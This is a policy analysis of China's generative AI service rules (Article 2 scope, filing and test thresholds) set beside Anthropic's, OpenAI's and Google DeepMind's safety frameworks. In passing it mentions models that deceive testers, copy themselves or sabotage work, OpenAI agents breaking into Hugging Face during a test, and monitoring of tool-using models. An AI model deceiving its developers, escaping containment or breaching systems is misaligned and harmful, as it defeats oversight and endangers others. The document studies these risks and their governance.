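# What China's AI service rules and Western developers' safety frameworks leave uncovered

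## Rules for services and rules for developers

Generative AI models learn patterns from data and produce text, images, audio or video. Since 2023, governments have passed laws on them, and the companies that build the most capable models have published rules for themselves. China's main regulation on generative AI applies to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers apply to each company's own models. Some uses of AI fall under both kinds of rule, and some fall under neither.

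A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates triggers with two older American industries. Drug regulation attaches to the product, so each new drug sets off its own requirements. Much of banking regulation attaches to the firm and varies with the firm's size. One reason for the difference, according to the paper, is that a shipped drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight.

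A rule that applies only above a set amount of training compute can miss capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They would rather regulate firms, for instance any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also object to rules that apply to uses of AI, because a tendency to deceive, if a model has one, probably arises in training, and the people who later use the model can hardly detect it. Their spending threshold deliberately exempts small firms, so it would also miss a small firm that built a dangerous model.

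### Models, services and developers

A model, in the narrow sense, is a set of learned numerical parameters called weights. A service is a product through which people use the model, such as a chat app or an API (an interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model). The developer is the company that trained the model. A company that builds a service on someone else's model is a downstream provider, and one model can have hundreds of them.

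Chinese official figures count services. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing procedure by 31 October. It separately counts 955 applications or features that call a model already on file. Neither number equals the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. A single model can appear twice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how the Chinese company Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and once for its products for business clients.

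### The Interim Measures

The regulation behind these filings is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (the Interim Measures), which seven Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The first signatory was the Cyberspace Administration, which also polices online content. The Interim Measures cover "providers", meaning organisations and individuals that use generative AI to offer services, including through an API, but Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must keep prohibited content out of what their services generate, protect users' personal information and handle complaints. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the April 2023 draft was much stricter, and the regulators softened it after Chinese scholars published criticisms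 and companies, including Baidu, lobbied for changes.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, according to Bit Wise, this generally covers every chatbot and image generator open to the public.

Article 17 requires a filing, which commentators often loosely call "licensing". Article 23 mentions permits only where another law requires them. The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave providers ten working days after launch to file, so the filing was a notice rather than a request for permission. For generative AI, the regulator added a second, more demanding procedure before launch. The company gives officials test accounts to try the model, and it may have to adjust the model several times before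 they accept the filing.

Scholars have read the registration procedure in opposite ways. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who holds that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews with Chinese lawyers, from April to June 2024, fit Sheehan's account better, since they show that officials can keep a product offline. One lawyer added that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the tests that providers run, also uses the word "license". The word describes the effect on a public launch fairly well, but a Chinese company does not need a licence to train a model.

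### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. It binds the company that writes it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework came out that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more later did the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver.

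Most of the twelve frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help a person with little training make a biological weapon, and others concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company then tests the model, trying to draw out everything it can do. If the results approach a threshold, the company has to protect the weights better against theft and restrict what users can get from the model. Many frameworks provide for a halt if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for stopping a release in nine and conditions for stopping development in eight. By METR's count, though, three of the twelve contain no capability thresholds.

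### Coverage, demands and enforcement

Discussions of these rules often run together whether a rule covers a situation, what it then demands, and whether anyone enforces it.

The Interim Measures cover nearly every public chatbot in mainland China, but their demands mainly concern content. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected the official tests to focus on content, and ChinaTalk found the same emphasis in a technical standard that lists 31 risks. So, at least in 2024, a completed filing was weak evidence that anyone had tested whether the model would help with weapons. Most safety frameworks focus instead on catastrophic harm.

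A 2026 legal article, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), describes a Chinese enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 and whose first targets included missing filings. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. That total includes other violations, so it does not show how many of them lacked a filing.

Nobody outside the company has comparable power over a voluntary framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five developers have fuller frameworks than before, but that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept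 them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The number of revisions does not show whether the rules became looser, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments. ARI is an American advocacy group that wants a binding federal law, which may affect its judgement.

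The first question is whether a rule applies, followed by what it requires and how it is enforced. Where a rule does not apply, it imposes no requirements to enforce, however strict it is elsewhere.

### One model in six situations

Suppose a company in Shanghai has published a safety framework and then trains a new language model. This example is hypothetical because none of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, but it lets both kinds of rule apply to the same model. The model can be in several of these situations at once.

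1. The company trains the model and its staff test it. The Interim Measures do not apply, because Article 2 leaves out research and development that has not led to a public service. They can reach back later, since Article 7 makes a provider answerable for the lawful sources of its training data. This situation is common in practice: the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, of which only about 45% had completed a filing, and Bit Wise notes that 60 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to put them online. A safety framework will usually apply already. Nine of METR's twelve fix when tests take place, typically during training as well as before and after release.

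2. The company puts the finished model to work inside its own walls, where it writes code or, in an example of Ball and Ramakrishnan's, makes money on the financial markets. The article on Mondaq treats a tool that only employees can reach as outside the Interim Measures in principle, although laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. The framework may cover this use, since the developer is the same. Much depends on its wording. If a company promises safeguards before "deployment" and by that means release to customers, internal use can begin without them.

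3. The company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Now the Interim Measures apply in full, and the company must file. If a retailer adds the model to its shopping app through the API, the retailer registers the app with the local cyberspace office, a lighter procedure. A retailer that substantially retrains the model may need a filing of its own, though no published rule fixes how much retraining is enough. The framework applies as well, and all twelve in METR's survey contain safeguards for release. It does not bind the retailer, who meets it only in the limits that the developer has built into the API.

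4. The company offers the same chatbot in Brazil and keeps mainland users out. The Interim Measures no longer apply, because the public they protect is the mainland public. Bit Wise thought it possible that some companies would launch abroad first while they waited for their filing at home. (Traffic in the other direction is different: Article 20 provides for technical measures against foreign services that reach mainland users and break Chinese rules.) The framework should apply in Brazil as it does in China, since a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, and that does not change with the user's address.

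5. The company publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. On a plain reading of the Interim Measures, a file on a website is not yet a service that generates content for the public. The duties begin when somebody runs the model as such a service in mainland China, and according to the Mondaq article a company that does so with an unfiled open model, on its own servers and under its own name, should expect to need a filing. The framework can govern the decision to publish, because the developer can test the model first and hold it back. Afterwards the developer can no longer watch how people use the copies or recall them, and a stranger who strips out the safeguards has broken no promise.

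6. The same model comes from a company that has no framework. For a public service in mainland China this makes no difference, since the duty to file does not depend on one. For training, internal use and service abroad, neither kind of rule now applies, and for published weights none does until someone offers a service with them in mainland China. Such companies are not rare or obscure. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had signed the Seoul commitments and still had no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Only a law can bind a developer that has made no promise, and California has passed one, SB 53, which requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

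## China's 2023 generative AI rules and the limits set by Article 2

In the Shanghai example, the model stayed the same, but the Interim Measures applied only in some situations. The difference comes from Article 2, which has three paragraphs. The first defines the services the rules cover. The second leaves news, publishing, film and artistic work to any special rules for those fields. The third excludes organisations that work on generative AI without serving the mainland public.

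### The wording of Article 2

The first paragraph of Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide "services to the public in the [mainland] PRC", in the English translation of the Chinese central government's text. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content, so a trained model on a company's own servers is not yet a service. Article 22 separately defines the technology as models and related tools that can generate content. Neither article mentions price or size, so a free chatbot with three hundred users is a service to the public if anyone can sign up.

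"To the public" is the vaguest part of the clause because no article defines it. Article 22 defines users as organisations and individuals that use a service to generate content, so a company can be a user. It remains unclear whether a group of corporate customers counts as "the public".

"Within the territory" describes the public. The official Chinese version, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), uses 境内公众, "the public inside the territory", which means the mainland without Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Whether the rules apply depends on where the users are, regardless of the provider's nationality or the location of its servers. They therefore cover a foreign company that serves mainland users but did not cover the Shanghai company's chatbot in Brazil.

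The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts industry associations, enterprises, universities and research institutes, public cultural bodies and professional bodies that research, develop or use generative AI but have not offered it as a service to the mainland public. The list covers almost every organisation, so the exemption depends on whether an organisation has offered such a service, not on what type of organisation it is.

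Once a service opens, the exclusion ends, and several duties besides Article 7's rule on training data apply to earlier work. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination in the design of algorithms and the choice of training data. Article 8 sets rules for labelling data during research and development. Under Article 19, officials can ask a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithm works. If two companies trained identical models on identical data and only one later opened a public service, only that company would have to give officials these explanations under the Interim Measures.

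### What changed between the April draft and the final text

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published on 11 April 2023 applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the mainland public. The final text, issued three months later, drops the word for "develop" and adds the exclusion. PwC's client newsletter *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reports that the draft would have covered those who served the public directly or indirectly, while the final text covers only those who do so directly.

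That may overstate the draft's reach over pure research. The draft's clause also referred to services to the public, so a laboratory with no plan to release anything could have argued that the draft never covered it. The change probably mattered most to companies building a model that they or someone else meant to offer to the public.

The narrower scope came with lighter duties. 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the two texts by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sets out the changes article by article:

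- The draft's Article 6 required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI service opened to the public. Article 17 of the final text requires them only from services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people.
- Providers would have had to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. They now have to take effective measures to improve these qualities.
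- If a model produced prohibited content, the provider would have had three months to retrain it so that it could not do so again. The final text keeps the duty to correct the model and drops the deadline.
- The draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to end the service. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can now warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

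The Interim Measures do not explain the exclusion. Article 3 states only a general aim of giving development and security equal weight and encouraging innovation. Lawyers have offered more specific reasons. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, attribute the exclusion to public comments on the draft. They expected it to reduce the compliance burden during model development and reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI internally to improve efficiency. They also connect the new clauses promoting research and computing infrastructure with American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Cai (2023), at another Chinese firm, Zhong Lun, also sees the more restrained duties as a sign that the state wanted to encourage AI, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*.

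PwC suggests that the drafters may instead have wanted to leave room for separate laws on each kind of institution the exclusion names. This is a guess from the wording, and China's next general revision of its internet rules does not support it. In July 2026 the regulator asked for a second round of comments on that revision, in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The revision would again apply to internet information services in mainland China. Its new section on AI covers only the use of AI to provide such a service, according to a summary by the financial news outlet Yicai, 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

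Article 59 of the revision would regulate training by requiring that training data come from lawful sources and that training accord with "socialist core values", the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* (2026). A company that trained a model but offered no internet service would still be hard to fit within the revision's scope. By late August 2026 the government had not announced that it had adopted the revision.

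### Filing and registration, step by step

Every provider covered by Article 2 has duties on content and complaints and must label generated images and videos. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and filing, but only for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, a class that no article defines. A company can therefore be covered by Article 2 without having to file.

Two technical documents describe the assessment. The first, from February 2024, is 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), usually known by its number, TC260-003, and written by China's standards committee for cybersecurity. The second is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on the first and took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization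 Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself, but its introduction ties it to the work of filing and registration. A provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the lighter local registration is enough, as it was for the retailer in the Shanghai example. Otherwise it needs the national filing, which also starts at the local office.
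2. It assembles test material. The 2025 standard describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. There are two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The second includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive.
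3. It tests the training data and the model. People check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be free of the listed risks, and software checks a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be clean. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of the others.
4. It writes a report. TC260-003 lets the provider test itself or hire an outside assessor, and it requires three signatures, including that of the company's legal representative. A failed item does not sink the report automatically, since the provider can describe an equivalent measure or a plan to comply.
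5. Once officials have tried the service and accepted the filing, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, as the latest notice of the Cyberspace Administration of China reminds operators. When the provider makes an important change to the model, it has to assess it again.

The provider also needs the older algorithm filing, which it must keep up to date.

Both official counts are rising fast. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions from the totals gives the figures for the end of 2024. The totals for August 2026 come from ABC Color and those for October from the regulator.

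| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings, more than the whole of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, with 224 in September and October compared with 133 filings in the same two months. So much of the growth is in products that run on someone else's model, which officials have already examined. The rules also cover the settings where most people in China encounter generative AI. ABC Color cites an official estimate of more than 700 million users at the end of June 2026, over half the population.

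### Does a service have to use a filed model?

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use data and foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) from lawful sources, but it does not define what makes a model's source lawful.

Clause 6(a) of TC260-003 went further, requiring a provider that builds on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. This gave model developers a reason to file even if they never ran a chatbot. For example, a developer that sold model access to two hundred makers of public-facing apps would lose them all as customers if it did not file. The clause also shut out foreign models that nobody had filed in China.

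The 2024 document, TC260-003, requires a service to use a filed foundation model, but the wording of the 2025 standard does not. The 2025 standard only includes an item on telling users which foundation model the service uses, and that item is optional in the assessment. Officials may still insist on a filed model in practice. TC260-003 was never a law, but the 2025 standard contains no statement withdrawing it.

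A weaker version of the requirement remains, because only apps that call a filed model can register. An app maker that uses an unfiled model has to complete the national filing itself, including testing the model, before offering the app to the public.

Although the rules are for services, the tests also apply to the model itself. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so the 90% pass mark applies to raw answers, and a provider cannot reach it just by filtering out bad answers before users see them. The 2025 standard adds requirements on training. Providers must treat output safety as a main measure of quality during training, regularly check the model for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and keep training systems separate from those that serve users.

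These requirements have little to do with catastrophic harm. The 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it included no question bank or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. CSET's translators also question how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing new models quickly.

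### Who counts as the public

Lawyers interpret "the public" differently. PwC asks whether a company serves the public directly. It also notes that the rules exclude any service not offered to the public, whoever provides it, so the long list of excluded institutions seems unnecessary. PwC calls the language "insufficiently precise". The Han Kun lawyers do not use the directness test. They say the final text dropped the draft's requirement to verify users' identities partly because many services sold through APIs could not have complied. This assumes that companies selling API access are providers under the rules, even though they often reach consumers only through other firms.

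Article 22 supports Han Kun's reading here, because it lists APIs as a way of providing a service. PwC could answer that Article 2 uses the term "generative AI services" only for services to the public, so Article 22 covers only APIs open to the public. Neither firm says how large or how open a group must be to count as the public, and a regulator could decide several of the following cases either way.

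Article 2 in principle excludes a chatbot that only a company's own staff use. Nothing in the text suggests that a firm with 100,000 employees is treated differently from one with ten. The exclusion no longer fits if the company also lets its customers log in.

An interface sold only to businesses is much harder to classify. On PwC's reading, the rules don't cover the seller, because it reaches consumers only through its customers, and the customer that runs a public app is the provider. On the other reading, the seller may be a provider itself, especially if any company can open an account. If all its customers use the interface internally, the seller has a good argument that the rules don't cover it. If some of them run public apps, the seller has a commercial reason to file whether or not the rules cover it, since its customers can then register instead of filing.

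China's rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, may also apply to the seller. They cover technology that generates text, voices, images and similar content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by three Han Kun lawyers (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that these rules require both service providers and "technical supporters" to make an algorithm filing if the service could sway public opinion. A company that supplies the model behind a public app could therefore have to make that filing even if the Interim Measures did not apply to it.

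Some business tools produce output that consumers eventually see, and whether Article 2 applies depends on who operates the tool. If an advertising agency writes slogans with a model, the public sees the slogans, but the text-generation service is provided to the agency, which does not offer consumers a way to generate anything. If a bank's customers type questions and a model answers them directly, the bank is providing a text-generation service to the public and falls within Article 2. It is unclear from the wording of Article 2 whether it covers an online shop that automatically generates a new product description for each visitor, because the model produces text for a member of the public on the spot but the visitor never gives it an instruction.

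The rules set no minimum number of users and make no exception for tests, so it is unclear when an invitation-only trial counts as a service to the public. A trial with a waiting list that anyone can join seems public, while one limited to twenty partner companies under contract does not. Even if Article 2 covers a small trial, the provider may avoid the filing, because a service with a few hundred users has little capacity to mobilise society. The other duties, such as handling complaints and protecting what users type in, would still apply.

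Whether the rules cover a university demonstration depends more on its audience than on the institution. Researchers who show a model's output in a lecture hall are not offering a service. If they put the same model on an open web page where mainland users can type their own questions, they are offering one, even if a research institute runs the page. A tool for the university's own students resembles the staff chatbot, but students are not employees, so a cautious university lawyer would probably want to ask the local cyberspace office before launching it.

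### Foreign services that reach mainland users

Article 20, which covers technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, was not in the April draft. Under it, the national regulator notifies other bodies, which then take the measures. Duan and colleagues expect these measures to mean cutting off access to foreign websites and apps, and PwC reads the article the same way.

App stores can have the same effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an early analysis of the filing rules, reports that the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in China on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and it referred to the deep synthesis rules. A private company had already done much of what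 Article 20 now provides for, under the older regulation.

Article 20 applies to the connection between a foreign service and its mainland users. It does not require the foreign developer to test its model, sets no fine for the developer, and has no effect on what the developer does elsewhere. But according to Duan and colleagues, a domestic company that builds a foreign service into its own product has to meet the Interim Measures itself, and officials can penalise it under Article 21 if it does not. Article 92 of the July 2026 revision of the internet rules would, in United Daily News's account, directly require foreign organisations and individuals that provide internet services to the mainland to obey the relevant Chinese laws. A foreign company with no staff or assets in China could probably still ignore a penalty, which would leave the regulator able only to block the service.

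### For and against the exclusion

The exclusion makes sense for the harms that the Chinese tests look for. Of the 31 risks in the standards, 17 concern political, violent or discriminatory content. Another 12 concern commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights, such as defamation, and two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Most of these harms occur only when someone reads the output. A defamatory statement in a laboratory log, for example, hurts nobody until it gets out. Rules that apply from public launch therefore take effect roughly when the harm begins, and officials can find a public chatbot far more easily than a private experiment. The exclusion also spares the many academic and company projects that will never have users.

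Article 2's limit is less suited to harms that happen during training, such as copying personal data or copyrighted works into a training set. China's personal data and copyright laws apply to those regardless of Article 2, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

The serious difficulty is with the dangers that TC260-003 mentioned but did not test for. A model that deceives its testers or tries to copy itself could do so before anyone outside the company has seen it. It takes only one capable user to make malware or weapons with a model, and that user might be an employee or someone who stole a copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive probably arises in training, so a test at launch comes after the period when the developer could most easily have noticed and corrected it. A company may also use its most capable model only internally, in which case it never makes the filing.

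A company planning a public launch has good reason to look early for prohibited content, since a model that fails at filing costs money. It has no such incentive to check whether the model helps with weapons, because the filing tests have no category for this and the company would lose nothing at that stage by not checking. Defenders of Article 2 can argue that the Interim Measures were never meant to cover the research stage and that other instruments can. China has since published guidance on that stage, but it is not binding.

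Deleting the exclusion alone would therefore do little about severe risks. A laboratory would have to test a model that no outsider could use with the 2,000 questions about subversion, discrimination and defamation, and would learn almost nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Adding weapons tests to the filing without changing Article 2 would do more, since officials would see the results before a model reached hundreds of millions of people. Models that companies keep for their own use would still go untested, unless the developer had promised to test them or another law required it.

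## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say their frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to test their models for severe risks. Their capability thresholds apply in every country, but the protection varies with how a model is used, because the companies promise different things for training, internal use and release, and very little for models that other people have altered. If the promises protected every use equally, they would make up for much of what Article 2 leaves out, at least for these three companies.

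### The versions in force in late 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It then revised the policy four times, and the fourth revision, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving safeguards, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report explains what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

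Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Axios called the planned change a rewrite.

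Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new safeguards for research, internal use and release. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the rewritten framework by then. The new safeguards may be stricter than version 2, but if OpenAI has described them only in a post, it can change them without issuing a new version of the framework.

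METR's December 2025 comparison uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is built around "Critical Capability Levels". To set each level, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover misuse by people, the automation of machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

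### What the clauses promise for each use

In the table, a duty is something the company has promised to do, and an intention is a goal it allows itself to miss. The entries for Google DeepMind come from METR's comparison, which sorts clauses under nine headings and has no separate heading for internal use, published weights or resale.

| Use of the model | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
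|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Intention to log and check development work; duty to delay only under conditions about competitors | Duty: security controls at High, full safeguards at Critical | Duty to halt if safeguards are not ready |
| Internal use | Duty to report on models that add significantly to certain risks | Duty: same as for training; a 2026 post adds a safety review | No METR heading |
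| External release | Duty to keep up weapons safeguards and report on every public model | Duty: full safeguards before release at High | Duty to apply safeguards, and to hold back a release if they are not ready |
| Published weights | No clause | Duty, if publication counts as deployment | No METR heading |
| Models altered or resold by others | Duty to review major contracts; no clause on altered models | Duty on OpenAI only, for its own service | No METR heading |
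| Limit by country | None | None in the thresholds | None in the thresholds |

**Training.** OpenAI has the clearest duty of the three companies. Once a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards even if it does not plan to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at that level, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still stopped because they did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

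The August post also describes requirements that go beyond the framework. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Before that summer, the company concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and left some training runs with tools unmonitored.

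Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models already in use by the public or Anthropic's staff, so they don't cover a model still in training. Anthropic does plan to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems. It sets out its more ambitious safety goals in the Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments".

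**Internal use.** Anthropic reports on an internal model only if it determines that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If an unreleased model could help an employee make a biological weapon but did not increase either of these risks, Anthropic would not have to report on it until release.

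Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model qualifies, but no clause sets a deadline for the determination. If its researchers started using a model on 1 March and the company made that determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due by 31 May, three months after they started using the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside customers. It also has a section on a review before internal deployment, so the company's practice goes further than its duty to report.

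OpenAI's wording is less clear about internal use. A model at High needs security controls during development, but OpenAI's duty to minimise the risk of severe harm from such models applies "before they are deployed", which may or may not include use by staff. OpenAI's November post settles this for current practice. It treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with a safety review before a model enters it, and reports that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

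All three companies promise the most about external release. OpenAI says it will not release a model at its High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on whether it has. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and controls on who may use the model without classifiers.

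**Published weights.** Anthropic's framework has no clause on publishing weights. A published model would presumably count as publicly deployed, so a Risk Report would have to cover it. Publishing the weights of a model that needs the weapons protections would also be hard, because the classifiers run on the company's servers and a downloaded copy would work without them. OpenAI treated publication as a release when it assessed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, under the Preparedness Framework. Both companies' duties end once the weights are published.

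**Models altered or resold by others.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must review major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with it. This review could stop a large partner from running a model without safeguards, but it does not cover a small company that buys ordinary API access, builds a medical chatbot and instructs it badly. Under either company's framework, such a customer is in the same position as the retailer in the Shanghai example.

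None of the thresholds mentions where the user is, so differences between countries come from laws. Anthropic handles statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework, as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". That document's contents page repeatedly uses "systemic risk", a term also used in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

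### Only the listed risks count

A framework covers a model only with respect to the harms on its list. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones
- AI systems that could sabotage important work because their goals are wrong
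- the automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users, though METR's list of the risks in the older version 2.2 included cyber operations. Anthropic promises to cover the four dangers "at a minimum" in a Risk Report, so it can assess others, but the policy does not oblige it to.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. After dropping this risk from its voluntary list, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which was written with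 regulators in mind.

Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, so a sufficiently persuasive model might reach one of its levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such category, and neither do Anthropic's four thresholds. If a campaign used a chatbot to flood Brazilian voters with false stories, China's Interim Measures would not apply. The developer's usage rules may still forbid the campaign (Anthropic says its Usage Policy deals with concerns outside its framework), but a breach of those rules would not require the developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay a model.

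The three companies set different thresholds even for risks they all cover, such as biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm is expected "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline is sensible, since otherwise each new model would look harmless compared with the one before it. But because the thresholds differ, the same model could cross one company's and not another's.

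### The company judges its own models

No outside authority decides when a model has reached one of these thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind its thresholds. According to the company's November post, the group may also review safety decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

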